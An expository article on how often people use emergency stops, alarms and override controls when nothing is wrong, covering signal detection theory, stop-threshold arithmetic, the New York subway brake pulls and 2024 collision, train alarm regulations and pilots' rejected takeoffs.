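# Unneeded Use of Emergency Stops and Human Override Controls: How Often It Happens and What Changes the Rate

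## What counts as an unneeded stop, and how its rate is measured

An emergency stop is a control that lets a person halt a machine at once when something seems to be going wrong. Trains have brake handles, assembly lines have cords or buttons, and reactor control rooms have a switch that shuts down the chain reaction. Software has similar controls, such as the key a user presses to interrupt an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision). People also use these controls when nothing is wrong. Unneeded stops waste time and money and sometimes injure people, but discouraging them is risky because most ways of doing so may also discourage the stops that prevent accidents.

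### Stop controls, overrides and automatic trips

ISO (2006), the international standards organisation, defines an emergency stop as a function that averts or reduces hazards to people, machinery or work in progress and is triggered by a single human action. A later edition of the standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), also requires the function to work at all times and to take priority over the machine's other functions. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists palm buttons, wires, ropes, bars, handles and foot pedals as possible controls, and requires the machine to stay off until someone resets it. The reset is usually the smallest part of the time, money and risk involved in getting a stopped system running again.

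ISO wrote its definition for factory machinery. A wider term, stop control, covers any device or command a person uses to halt a system. A person overrides a system when they replace its action or decision with another, whether or not they halt the system. For example, a driver overrides a self-driving car by taking the wheel, and a loan officer overrides scoring software by approving an applicant it rejected. Overrides raise the same measurement problems as stops, and the same terms apply to both.

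Machines also stop automatically, or trip, when a sensor reading passes a set value. Automatic trips have their own large engineering literature and reveal little about human judgement, but records often don't separate them from stops that people make. The Home Office's *False alarms dataset guidance* (2019), which explains how English fire services classify their call-outs, has a category for false alarms "due to apparatus". It includes every alarm that the equipment raised by itself and every alarm that a person set off by accident. International Fire and Safety Journal's *Home Office releases detailed fire and rescue incident statistics for England* puts 183,115 of the 254,041 false alarms of 2024 in that category. The total doesn't show how many of those alarms were set off by people.

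### Four kinds of unneeded stop

A person makes an unneeded stop when letting the system continue would have caused no harm. Engineers often call this a nuisance trigger, but the label covers at least four different events.

Accidental contact is the simplest case, as when a rucksack catches the handle or an elbow hits the button. Misuse is deliberate. The person knows that nothing is wrong and uses the control for another reason, such as to play a joke or get off the train. In an honest mistake, the person mistakenly believes there is a danger, for example after taking steam for smoke. In a precautionary stop, the person correctly judges that a danger may develop, but it doesn't. For example, a crane operator might halt a lift because the wind is rising, and then the wind drops.

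Fire codes make some of these distinctions. SecurityInfoWatch's *Playing Hide and Seek with NFPA 72 Definitions* reports that the American fire alarm code lists malicious, nuisance, unintentional and unknown alarms as types of "unwanted alarm", meaning any alarm that does not result from a potentially hazardous condition. Under a test like this, the crane operator's stop was warranted because the rising wind was potentially hazardous, although it was unneeded by the test of what would have happened. *Identifying Characteristic Fire Properties with Stationary and Non-Stationary Fire Alarm Systems* summarises a European specification that lists deliberate triggering separately from alarms that people raise in good faith, for example because they misinterpreted what they saw.

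Research on warning devices also distinguishes mistakes from precautions. *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, Jones's MIT master's thesis on forward collision warnings, gives two reasons why an alert can prove unnecessary. Either the sensor identified a hazard that was not there, or the hazard was real but the situation changed so that it no longer threatened anyone. Better sensors would remove the false identifications but would do much less about real hazards that later pass, because nobody can know at the time of the alert that they will. Waiting to find out would use up the time the driver has to react.

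Accidental contact and misuse differ from the other kinds of unneeded stop because neither is a response to evidence of danger. Telling people to be surer before they stop a system will not prevent accidental contact, such as a rucksack catching on a handle. These events happen often enough to matter. Essex County Fire and Rescue Service (2025) recorded 1,190 false alarms that people set off accidentally or carelessly over the five years to 2022/23, and 443 malicious activations of a call point or alarm. Any overall rate of unneeded stops combines the four kinds, so two sites with the same rate may have quite different problems.

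### Justified and needed

Whether a stop was needed depends on what would have happened without it, while whether it was justified depends on what the person knew, or could reasonably have known, when making it. A stop can therefore be justified but unneeded, or the reverse.

Legal rules tend to depend on whether a stop was justified, which is different from whether it was needed. Ireland's *Railway Safety Act 2005* makes it an offence for a passenger to use a train's emergency cord "without reasonable and sufficient cause", with a fine of up to €3,000, a month in prison, or both. Suppose a passenger smells burning, sees haze in the carriage and pulls the cord, and the crew find that the smoke drifted in from a bonfire beside the track. The stop was unneeded because the train could have continued safely, but the passenger had good cause to pull the cord. A stop can also be needed but unjustified,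 as when a bored teenager pulls the cord for fun and the train halts just short of a fallen tree.

An unneeded stop is weak evidence that the person did something wrong. Careless people make more unneeded stops than careful ones, but when people rightly stop a system whenever there is a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe, about 99 in 100 of those stops will turn out to be unneeded.

It is hard to tell whether a stop was needed because, once a train has stopped, nobody can observe what it would have done otherwise. Judgements about the use of brake handles and stop buttons therefore usually rest on someone's opinion afterwards. In English fire statistics, the lead officer at the scene decides the classification, which the Home Office acknowledges is a judgement call. Developers of self-driving cars can do somewhat better with counterfactual replay, which simulates what would have happened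 if the person had not intervened.

### The four outcomes, and the one that leaves no record

Put danger on one side of a table and the person's action on the other, and there are four possible outcomes.

| | Danger present | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| Person stops the system | Needed stop (true positive) | Unneeded stop (false positive, false alarm) |
| Person lets it continue | Missed stop (false negative) | Correct decision to continue (true negative) |

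A needed stop is one that prevented or reduced harm. A missed stop is when a person could and should have stopped the system but did not. Some cases don't fit these definitions neatly. A stop may come too late to help, or a danger may give no sign that anyone could have acted on, in which case the resulting harm doesn't count as a missed stop.

The table comes from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. According to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025), the theory's central quantities date from the Second World War era. Post-war radar researchers plotted them on a graph called the ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic"), which psychologists then adopted. The curve plots the share of real dangers that people catch against the share of safe cases in which they raise a false alarm.

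Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain why the two shares move together. Evidence of danger varies in strength, and its range in safe situations overlaps with its range in dangerous ones, so a decision-maker has to pick a cut-off within the overlap. For a person with a stop control, this cut-off is the stop threshold, which is how likely or serious a danger must seem before the person stops the system. In their breast cancer screening example, a radiologist who acts on a 5% probability of cancer finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 healthy women. If the radiologist lowers the threshold to 2%, with no change in the ability to detect cancer, those figures rise to 95 of the cancers and 50 of the healthy women.

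Better evidence can help the same person miss fewer real dangers and make fewer unneeded stops. Swets and colleagues report an experiment in which general radiologists read mammograms unaided and then, months later, with a checklist of features and a statistical estimate of the probability of cancer. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the aided readers would catch 80% of cancers, compared with 67% for the unaided readers. They could instead keep catching 67% and cut false alarms from 20% to 8%. A fall in unneeded stops may therefore mean that people have become better at recognizing danger, or only that they have become more reluctant to stop, and the count of unneeded stops alone is not enough to tell which.

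Two figures summarise most records of stops. The activation rate is the number of stops per unit of exposure, such as a takeoff or an operating hour. It measures how much disruption the operator has to plan for. The needed share is the number of needed stops divided by all stops. It measures how strongly a stop suggests that there was a danger. Suppose passengers on one railway stop trains 1,000 times a year and ten of those stops are needed, while passengers on a second railway of the same size stop trains 100 times a year and one stop is needed. The needed share is 1% on both. The second railway has a tenth of the disruption, and either it also has a tenth of the danger or its passengers fail to stop the train in nine emergencies a year.

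Neither figure can settle which, because neither includes missed stops. A stop leaves traces such as a latched button, a delay or a crew sent to look, but a decision to continue leaves none unless harm follows, and many missed stops cause no harm. A count of pulled train brakes, like the one for New York's subway, cannot include the passenger who saw a coat caught in a door and did nothing. Medicine has the same problem. Swets and colleagues point out that pathologists examine tissue mainly from patients already judged positive, while confirming that a patient was healthy can take years of follow-up. Unneeded stops can also go unrecorded. For example, English fire services do not have to report a call if control turns the engines around before they arrive.

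Most recorded misses, cases where someone should have stopped but didn't, ended in an accident. Anyone who compares a long log of harmless stops with a short list of accidents will tend to conclude that people stop too readily, even if they stop too rarely.

### The arithmetic of rare danger

Suppose one opportunity in 100,000 carries a real danger, where an opportunity might be a journey, a takeoff or an hour of operation. People stop for 95% of the dangers, and they also make one mistaken stop in every 1,000 safe opportunities. Ten million opportunities would then include 100 dangers, which lead to 95 needed stops, and 9,999,900 safe opportunities, which lead to about 10,000 mistaken ones. The needed share is therefore 95 out of 10,095 stops, or roughly one in 100.

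| Per 10 million opportunities | One mistaken stop per 1,000 safe opportunities | One per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | 100 | 100 |
| Needed stops | 95 | 95 |
| Missed stops | 5 | 5 |
| Unneeded stops | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Needed share | 0.9% | 8.7% |

If people made mistakes a tenth as often, about 9% of stops would be needed. For half of all stops to be needed, the mistake rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000. Catching more dangers has little effect on the share of stops that are needed, which would still be about 1% if people caught all 100.

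The needed share also depends heavily on how common danger is, which the people at the controls do not influence. If danger becomes ten times as common and their behaviour stays the same, the needed share again rises to about 9%. A low needed share at a very safe plant may reflect the safety of the plant more than the jumpiness of its staff.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, showed that even when a warning system has a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate, the probability of a collision given an alarm can be quite low because collisions are rare. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, drawing partly on their work, notes that rare hazards push the false-alarm rate up further if the designer also wants few misses.

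The Fire Protection Association reports that English fire services handled nearly 130,000 incidents in 2021/22 that they classed as automatic fire alarms at the time of the call. Of these, 2.1% were fires and 97.5% were false alarms. Detectors set off most of these alarms, which suggests that the share of needed alarms can be this low even when fear plays no part.

### When stopping is the better bet

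None of this arithmetic shows whether a needed share of 1% is too low. That depends on what the two kinds of error cost.

Let p be the probability of danger as the person sees it. Let C be the cost of an unneeded stop, resumption cost included, and let B be the net benefit of a needed one, meaning the harm avoided minus whatever the stop itself cost. Compared with letting the system run, a stop gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. Its average value is

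p × B − (1 − p) × C

and this is above zero when

p > C / (C + B).

The right-hand side is the best threshold for stopping. If an unneeded stop does as much harm as a needed one does good, the person should stop when danger is more likely than not. If B is nine times C, the threshold is 10%. If B is 1,000 times C, it is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%.

Several fields have arrived at the same rule. In medicine it is named after Pauker and Kassirer, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) set out their version step by step in *The threshold model revisited*. They write H for the net harm of treating a healthy patient and get a threshold of 1/(1 + B/H), which is equivalent to H/(H + B). *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want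 to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies the rule to the body's defences, such as panic and vomiting. In his example, an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories, while staying would lose the animal 10,000 calories if the noise was a lion, so fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of flights will be false alarms and still be normal, but that figure applies only to noises right at the threshold. Some noises will be much more likely to be a lion, so the overall proportion of false alarms should be somewhat lower, though his main point that frequent false alarms can be normal still holds.

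With a ratio of 1:1,000 and C counted as one unit, the 95 needed stops in the earlier example gain 95,000 units and the 10,000 unneeded ones lose 10,000. The net gain is 85,000, even though about 99 stops in 100 achieve nothing. Suppose management then urges people to be more careful about stopping. Unneeded stops fall tenfold, to 1,000, but people hesitate and catch 85 dangers instead of 95. The needed share of stops rises from 0.9% to 7.8%, yet the net gain falls to 84,000, because at this ratio avoiding 9,000 unneeded stops offsets only nine of the ten additional misses.

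Some of the original 10,000 stops may still not have been sensible, because the threshold applies to each decision, while the needed share is an average over all of them. If half of the stops came from a rattle that never accompanies danger, for example, training people to ignore it would save 5,000 units at no risk. The formula also does not justify stops from accidental contact or misuse, since they do not increase the number of dangers caught.

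The formula contains no base rate, meaning no figure for how common danger is in general. Yet Kaivanto and Steel (2019), writing about how scientists should set standards of evidence, argue that signal detection theory rules out choosing a threshold without one. The two claims are compatible. C/(C + B) is a threshold on the probability of danger, and a person needs the base rate to get from a noise or a smell to a probability. Swets and colleagues give the version for raw evidence, which they credit to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954). In the notation used here, a person should stop when the evidence is at least

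(probability of no danger ÷ probability of danger) × (C ÷ B)

times as likely to appear in a dangerous situation as in a safe one. With one danger in 100,000 and a ratio of 1:1,000, this comes to about 100. That is a demanding standard. In practice, Swets and colleagues say, thresholds on this scale run from about one-fifth to about five. Their examples are mostly diagnostic problems with far more common conditions, so the comparison is loose, but it hints that habits formed where trouble is frequent may produce a great many stops where it is rare.

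The formula is hard to use because people seldom have a number for p and disagree about B and C. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that doctors have made little use of the threshold model because its answers often looked implausible compared with what doctors actually do. Their revised model includes a term for how heavily a particular patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. C may not be constant. If unneeded stops make people slower to respond to later ones, each does harm beyond the delay it causes.

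There is often a third option between acting and doing nothing. In Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the doctor can also order a test, which replaces the single threshold with two. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats at once above the upper one. The equivalent for machines is a graded stop, which first calls for help, slows the system or holds it, and halts it fully only if the problem is not resolved. A graded stop lets people respond to a low probability of danger with little disruption, provided that the danger leaves enough time for someone to look.

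## Emergency brakes and alarms used by train passengers

Trained staff operate most stop controls, but anyone on a train can usually reach the emergency handle or alarm. Passengers can rarely see the track ahead, and many have never read the instructions. Some railways let passengers brake the train directly, while others let them ask the driver to brake.

### New York's 30 emergencies

People pulled emergency brakes on the New York subway 1,748 times in 2023, according to FOX 5 New York's *Pranksters pulling emergency brakes on subways pose real danger to passengers*. The figures came from the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway. The pulls caused more than 7,365 delays, or about four each. Only 30 of the pulls were for actual emergencies, so if those were the only ones needed, 1.7% of pulls were needed.

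It isn't clear that every non-emergency pull was vandalism. The MTA classified the pulls itself, and neither press report of the figures explains who at the agency decided which were real emergencies, or on what evidence. FOX 5 calls all 1,748 pulls "vandalism incidents" but then contradicts itself by saying that 30 were emergencies. Janno Lieber, the MTA's chief executive, said only that most of the pulls were vandalism, in a radio interview covered by amNewYork. That leaves an unknown number of honest mistakes and precautions.

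The MTA also defines proper use of the brake narrowly. It tells riders to pull it only if the train's continued movement puts people in immediate danger, and to call the crew on the intercom for most fires, crimes or medical emergencies. By that rule, a passenger who pulls the cord because a stranger has collapsed has misused it, even though the stranger needs help. It is unclear whether the MTA counted such cases among the 30.

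If Lieber is right about vandalism, it is the main reason so few of the pulls were needed, though even careful people can produce a share this low when danger is rare. Suppose vandals made 1,548 of the 1,748 pulls. The remaining 200 would include the 30 emergencies, so people who pulled the brake in earnest would have been right 15% of the time. The MTA's total is not enough to tell whether the true figure is nearer 2% or 50%.

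The figures became news because of a collision in January 2024. The federal report on that collision, published in October 2025, contains no count for a later year.

### Why other railways' figures are hard to compare

Britain, one of its train operators and Toronto have published figures that look similar but count different things.

| | Period | What was counted | Activations | Real emergencies | Delay |
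|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York subway | 2023 | Emergency brake pulls | 1,748 | 30 | More than 7,365 delays |
| Britain | Year to August 2019 | Communication, door and emergency alarms | Over 8,500 | Not given | Over 174,000 minutes |
| South Western Railway | December 2021 to May 2022 | Alarms used incorrectly | 176 | Excluded from the count | 1,825 minutes |
| Toronto subway | 2014, to late November | Passenger assistance alarms | 2,677 | About a third | 2 to 20 minutes to respond to each |

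The British total comes from the Rail Delivery Group, which represents the train companies, and was reported in BBC News' *Train emergency alarm delays rise as more passengers call for help*. The average delay was about 20 minutes per activation. Passengers made 1.8 billion journeys in the year to March 2019, so there was roughly one activation for every 210,000 journeys. Two years earlier, there had been just over 7,000 activations and just under 132,000 minutes of delay. Activations therefore rose by about a fifth and total delay by about a third, so the average delay per activation also rose slightly.

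None of this gives a rate of unneeded stops, because some of the alarms only open a line to the driver and the group did not say how many activations were justified. The companies disagreed about passengers' motives. Greater Anglia blamed many alarms on "malicious acts", which included alarms set off by people who had missed their stop, while Southern said it generally trusted passengers' judgement. One passenger, whose packed train was delayed by about 28 minutes after an alarm, told the BBC that someone had probably triggered it in desperation at the lack of space, but that the crush might have pressed someone against it by accident. Since even a passenger in the carriage could not be sure, it is unlikely that national data could reliably separate pleas for help from accidental contact.

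South Western Railway counted only the activations it considered incorrect, so the share of all activations that were unneeded can't be calculated. Rail Business Daily reports 176 incorrect activations in six months, with nine cancelled services and a little over ten minutes of delay per activation. The company's examples mix different kinds of event. One passenger had left luggage on the platform and another claimed to have dropped a phone out of the window, and neither problem put anyone in danger. A third was worried about an unattended bag and caused a 17-minute delay, the longest of the four examples. That stop was precautionary, and some people would call it responsible. The company presumably objected to how the passenger raised the concern, since it asks passengers to speak to staff, wait for the next station or text the police.

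In Toronto, a much larger share of activations were for real emergencies. *TTC unveils new campaign for emergency alarms on subways* (Jarrell, 2014) reports the transit commission's finding that two thirds were not emergencies, which implies that nearly 900 were. The difference from New York is probably due to the alarm's purpose, not to more sensible passengers. Toronto's alarm summoned help, and the commission's chief executive told passengers to think of it as 911, the emergency phone number. A heart attack was a good reason to press it, whereas in New York passengers should respond to a heart attack by using the intercom instead of the brake. A fair comparison of the two cities would add New York's intercom calls to its brake pulls.

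### The collision of 4 January 2024

Most unneeded stops cause delays of a few minutes, but one on the New York subway led to a collision 48 minutes later, according to the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *New York City Transit Train Collision* (2025).

At about 2:11 p.m., after a ten-car train arrived at 79th Street station, a passenger pulled the emergency brake cords in several cars. The NTSB's preliminary account, *New York City Transit Train-to-Train Collision* (2024), identifies these as the first five cars. The crew could not reset the brakes. A supervisor and a car inspector came to help, but they could not reset them either because one of the emergency brake valves was leaking air. The crew took the train out of service and cleared it of passengers.

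To get the train to a maintenance yard, the supervisor and the inspector isolated the front five cars from the rear five and cut out the front cars' brakes and motors. Staff could then drive the train only from the sixth car, where the driver could not see ahead. The isolation also disconnected the buzzer, intercom and public address system between the two halves. The supervisor took the controls in the sixth car, and the original driver went to the front as a flagger to watch the track and give instructions by handheld radio.

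As the train approached 96th Street, the flagger saw a yellow signal and radioed the supervisor to slow down. He got no reply. He tried the buzzer, the intercom and the public address system, then switched to a system-wide radio channel and called urgently for a stop. The supervisor told investigators that he had stopped hearing commands about halfway along the platform and had begun to brake. The investigators could not confirm his account because the train had no event recorder.

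At 2:59:19 the front of the train passed a red signal. In the subway, an arm on the track bed rises at a red signal and triggers the emergency brakes of any train that passes. The arm worked, but the brakes on the front cars had been disabled. The train ran on 207 feet and hit the fifth car of a passenger train that was crossing onto its track on a clear signal. Eighteen passengers and six employees suffered minor injuries, and the damage came to about $13 million.

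The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the transit agency's inadequate procedures for driving divided trains from anywhere but the front, which led to the crew failing to stop at the red signal. It listed the cut-out brakes and the outdated radio network as contributing factors. It mentioned the pulled cords in its account of events but did not list them among the causes.

That seems right, because a faulty brake valve or motor can also force staff to move a train this way. Rich Davey, who ran the subway at the time, said such moves happened about 10 to 12 times a week, according to amNewYork's *NTSB report faults vandalism, radio communication breakdown for 1 train derailment* (2024). When investigators repeated the journey with the crew's radios, only 5 of 25 test messages came through clearly and completely. The rules required crews to stop if they lost contact, but didn't specify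 how long a silence counted as lost contact. They also required a qualified employee in the front section to work the handbrakes if necessary. Nobody had that job on the day of the derailment, although the investigators concluded that handbrakes would not have stopped the train in time.

The vandal still started the sequence, because the train would not have needed moving if the cords had not been pulled. The collision caused the subway's first derailment in more than three years. If pulls at the 2023 rate led to one such collision every three years, the damage alone would add about $2,500 to the average cost of a pull. One accident is a poor basis for an estimate, but counting only delay minutes would leave this cost out.

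The agency can reduce that harm without changing how often people pull the brake. In February 2024 it ordered crews making these moves to stop immediately if they lost communication. In June it barred other trains from the same stretch of track during them.

### Who decides when the train brakes

New York's subway brake has the simplest design. On older cars passengers pull a cord, and on newer ones they open a compartment and pull down a handle. Either way the train halts at once, wherever it is, and cannot move until the crew has investigated and reset the brakes.

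Stopping immediately can make a real emergency worse. The MTA's *In an emergency* tells commuter rail passengers not to use the brake unless the train's forward motion threatens life and limb, and especially not in a tunnel, because having to reset it leaves the crew with fewer options. If a carriage is on fire, passengers can get off at the next station, but stopping in a tunnel leaves them in the smoke. The formula for the best stop threshold assumes that stopping helps when the danger is real, but stopping in a tunnel may do more harm than good, in which case even certainty about the fire does not justify pulling the handle.

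Toronto's alarm avoids this problem because it calls for help and leaves control of the train to the crew, who hold it at a platform while help comes. But when a passenger sees someone being dragged along by a closed door, the train needs to stop immediately, and talking to the driver takes too long.

European main-line trains combine a passenger alarm with an emergency brake. Under point 4.2.5.3 of the EU's rolling stock specification, Regulation 1302/2014 (European Union, 2025), an alarm activated while a train is standing at a platform or leaving one must apply the brakes directly and bring the train to a complete stop. The driver can cancel the braking only after the train has stopped. A train counts as leaving from the moment its doors lock until it has partly left the platform.

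Everywhere else, the driver has 10 ± 1 seconds to acknowledge the alarm. If the driver does nothing, the train must begin to brake automatically. If the driver acknowledges in time, the train keeps moving, and the driver can choose where to stop it. The driver can also override the automatic braking at any time. Passengers can't cancel an alarm, but they must be able to tell at the handle that the driver has acknowledged it. The driver must also be able to speak to people at the place where someone raised the alarm, or to any staff on board.

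The rules for platforms and for track between stations differ because the risks differ. Beside a platform, the typical danger is a person caught in a door, which can kill within seconds, and stopping there has few drawbacks and leaves passengers close to an exit. Between stations, the driver usually knows more than the passenger about where it is safe to stop, but waiting for the driver to decide takes time, and a train at 160 km/h covers about 440 metres in ten seconds. If the alarm system has failed or staff have isolated it, the regulation requires the older design, in which pulling the handle applies the brakes directly. BSI's *Railway applications passenger alarm system system requirements for mainline rail* gives the same aims for the European technical standard, including letting the driver keep the train moving or stop it at a safe location.

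The United States has a similar rule for its fastest trains, which can run at up to 220 mph. Section 238.731(d) of the federal code, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Trainset Structure*, requires that a passenger alarm trigger the emergency brake while the train is leaving a platform. Once the train is clear of the platform, the driver can keep control by acknowledging the alarm within a time limit. If the driver misses the limit, the train brakes to a stop unless the driver then intervenes. The code doesn't specify the limit, so each railway proposes one for the federal regulator to approve.

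Ordinary American passenger trains must still have a brake that passengers can apply directly. *Passenger Brake Alarm and Crew Emergency Brake Device* (American Public Transportation Association, 2024) is a standard for equipping new intercity and commuter trains with alarms that let the driver control the braking instead, but a railway needs a federal waiver to use it. The association argues that the driver knows the risks of stopping in tunnels, on bridges and high embankments, or in fire, smoke and floods. The standard does not cover separate urban systems like the New York subway.

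Giving the driver this choice creates a new way to miss a needed emergency stop, because the passenger may be right and the driver may carry on anyway. APTA requires the train's event recorder to log both the passenger's request and any override by the driver. An investigator could use these records to find alarms that drivers chose not to act on and check what happened next. This would fill some of the gap in evidence on missed stops, but only for dangers that a passenger noticed and reported.

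After the New York collision, an engineering professor at New York University, quoted by FOX 5 New York, proposed replacing the subway's cords with an alarm that leaves the braking to the driver. This would probably prevent many unneeded stops between stations. The European version may not have prevented the New York stop, because according to the final report the train was already at a platform, where a European alarm also brakes directly. A handle that sends an electrical signal might have avoided the valve leak that kept the train from restarting. Davey ruled out removing passengers' access to the brake, calling it "a tradeoff" because some riders had pulled the cord in true emergencies.

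### Fines, signs, covers and cameras

Railways have tried several ways to discourage unneeded activations, but the operators discussed here offered no figures to show that any of them worked.

Pulling the brake without cause carries a $100 fine in New York, and misusing an alarm on a British train can bring a £1,000 fine. Fines can only deter people who expect to be caught, and whoever pulled the cords at 79th Street got away. Lieber hoped that cameras would change this, but that was a forecast made days after an embarrassing accident. The MTA was gradually fitting cameras in every subway car, so it could have tested the idea by comparing pulls per car on trains with and without them.

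Newer subway cars have covered handles, but the 2023 total combines both types of car, so it also can't be used to compare covered and uncovered handles. Having to open a compartment should prevent most accidental contact and might deter someone acting on impulse, but it slightly delays a passenger trying to help when somebody's arm is in the door.

Signs are aimed at people who misunderstand the control. Toronto introduced new labels, posters showing a police officer, a firefighter and a paramedic, and a video, but Jarrell's article dates from the launch, so it has no results. Clear wording is hard to write because the right action varies between railways. Transport for London recommends using the alarm for a fire, while the New York subway tells riders not to use the brake in most fires. Both can be right because the controls do different things, but a visitor is unlikely to know that.

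Some alarms have causes that signs and fines cannot remove. Sam Jennings, a wheelchair user in London, told BBC News that she might have to use the emergency alarm because staff often failed to meet her train with a ramp. "If I can't get off at my stop - that's an emergency for me," she said. The train operator, Southern, agreed that she would be justified in using it and promised to find out why nobody had brought the ramp.

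## Pilots rejecting takeoffs

Airline pilots, unlike train passengers, are trained to decide whether to stop, and they know roughly what the consequences will be. A stop that does no harm in the first few seconds of a takeoff can wreck the aircraft half a minute later. To reject a takeoff, pilots pull the engines back to idle, brake as hard as they can and raise the speedbrakes, which are panels on the wings that help slow the aircraft.

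### V1 and the shrinking runway

During takeoff, an aircraft reaches a speed called V1 before or just as the pilot raises the nose. V1 depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. The *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety*, from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, describes V1 as both the highest speed at which a pilot can begin to stop and still halt on the runway, and the lowest speed at which the aircraft can lose an engine, continue and be 35 feet up by the runway's end. A lighter aircraft has room to spare, but few airlines calculate how much, so the FAA advises pilots to treat V1 as a limit however much runway seems to remain.

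A pilot rejecting a takeoff must have decided to stop and be starting to brake by V1, so the FAA considers "decision speed", as many pilots call V1, misleading. Near V1, a heavy jet covers 200 to 300 feet and gains 3 to 6 knots every second, so hesitating for a second or two uses up several hundred feet of runway. The brakes must also absorb four times as much energy to stop from 140 knots as from 70.

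Three stops from the guide, all listed by the FAA as successful, show how resuming a flight gets harder when the crew stops at a higher speed. One crew heard the takeoff warning horn at 5 knots, left the runway, reset the stabiliser and took off normally. Another crew heard the horn at 90 knots, found a lever slightly out of position and had to wait for the brakes to cool. A third crew stopped at 140 knots because of a burst tyre. A second tyre then burst, which knocked out two hydraulic systems and badly damaged the wing.

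Most faults become less urgent once the aircraft can fly. A crew that continues the takeoff with a burst tyre or a failed engine can work through the problem in the air and land with the full runway available.

### How often pilots stop, and at what speed

Nobody has complete records of rejected takeoffs by the world's airliners. The FAA's best estimate is one per 3,000 attempts. At that rate, a short-haul pilot making 80 departures a month would reject one about every three years, and a long-haul pilot making eight would reject one about every 30 years. *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010), a study for the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, estimates one in 1,800 from pilots' own reports, so the true rate is uncertain by a factor of nearly two.

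According to both sources, pilots make most stops early. *Takeoff Safety*, a set of slides from the United Nations aviation agency (ICAO), gives the distribution below. The last column applies it to the roughly 6,000 rejected takeoffs the FAA expected in a typical year with 18 million jet takeoffs.

| Speed when the stop began | Share of rejected takeoffs | Approximate number a year |
|---|---|---|
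| 80 knots or less | 76% | 4,600 |
| 80 to 100 knots | 18% | 1,100 |
| 100 to 120 knots | 4% | 240 |
| Above 120 knots | 2% | 120 |

The FAA estimates that crews rejected 143,000 takeoffs up to the end of 2003. It found 97, about one in 1,500, that ended in an overrun serious enough to count as an accident or serious incident. These overruns came mainly from the fastest 2% of stops, those from above 120 knots, which would number about 2,900. If nearly all the overruns came from that group, roughly one in 30 of these fast stops ended in one. This figure is rough because it combines two estimates, but it explains why pilots worry far more about fast stops than slow ones.

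### The study of 97 overruns

The FAA and the aviation industry began studying overruns after rejected takeoffs together around 1990. The later edition of their guide covers 97 of these events, involving Western-built jets, from 1959 to 2003. Of these, 57 were accidents, which killed more than 400 people. The other 40 were serious incidents that would probably have been accidents if the ground beyond the runway had been more hazardous. The analysts used the records to find out why each crew stopped, how fast the aircraft was going and what would have prevented the overrun.

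Crews began 55% of the stops after V1 and 25% at or below it, and the speed of the rest is unknown. About a third of the events happened on wet, snowy or icy runways. Only about a fifth of the stops were for engine failures or engine warnings, although pilots practise engine failure most. About as many were for wheel and tyre problems. The rest had many different causes, including birds, vibration, warning lights and badly loaded aircraft. In one case, the copilot's side window opened at four knots above V1 and the crew rejected the takeoff. The aircraft ran into a blast fence and caught fire.

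The study judged that 82% of the events were potentially avoidable. People could easily take this to mean that 82% of the stops were unneeded, but the figure has three parts:

| What would have avoided the overrun | Share of the 97 events |
|---|---|
| Continuing the takeoff | 52% |
| Stopping correctly | 15% |
| Better planning before the flight | 15% |
| Nothing (unavoidable) | 18% |

The aircraft could have taken off and landed safely in only 52% of the events, or about 50. The crews who showed poor stopping technique may have been right to stop, but they braked late, failed to raise the speedbrakes or didn't brake fully until late in the stop. The planning failures included loading errors, which can leave an aircraft unable to raise its nose, so some of those stops may have been needed too.

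The 52% is a judgement made in hindsight, and the FAA acknowledges that an analyst can't see the event as the crew saw it. The figure also can't be applied to all rejected takeoffs, because the study selected events by their outcome. It left out every fast stop that ended safely on the runway, whether or not the crew had good reason to make it. The share of all rejected takeoffs that were unneeded remains unknown.

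The analysts also looked for the opposite mistake and found virtually no commercial flight on which the crew decided to continue and the aircraft then proved unable to take off. Missed stops rarely leave a record, but an airliner that fails to take off almost always does, so this is unusually good evidence. It supports the advice to continue at high speed. It doesn't cover crews who should have stopped but took off safely anyway, and the FAA notes that when a crew continues a takeoff with a fault, the airline rarely reports it outside its own systems.

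### A threshold that changes with speed

A pilot should need stronger evidence of danger when stopping would do more harm, according to the formula for the best stop threshold. Pilots have no time to calculate this during a takeoff, so manufacturers and airlines give them a short list of acceptable reasons to stop for each speed range. The table combines ICAO's lists with guidance for speeds above V1 from *Rejected Takeoff*, an entry in SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference.

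| Speed | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|
| Up to 80 or 100 knots | System failure, unusual noise or vibration, tyre failure, abnormal acceleration, unsafe takeoff configuration, fire or fire warning, engine failure, aircraft unsafe or unable to fly |
| From there to V1 | Engine failure, fire, aircraft unsafe or unable to fly |
| Above V1 | Strong reason to believe that the aircraft will not fly |

The boundary between low and high speed, above which pilots have fewer reasons to stop, is 80 knots on Boeing aircraft and 100 knots on Airbus aircraft. Van Es found boundaries as low as 70 knots at some airlines. The choice of speed is partly a matter of convenience, because the monitoring pilot's speed call at the boundary also confirms that the two airspeed indicators agree and that the other pilot can still respond. An airline that lowers its boundary from 100 knots to 80 gives its pilots fewer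 reasons to stop between those speeds, so its rate of rejected takeoffs may fall even if its pilots' judgement stays the same.

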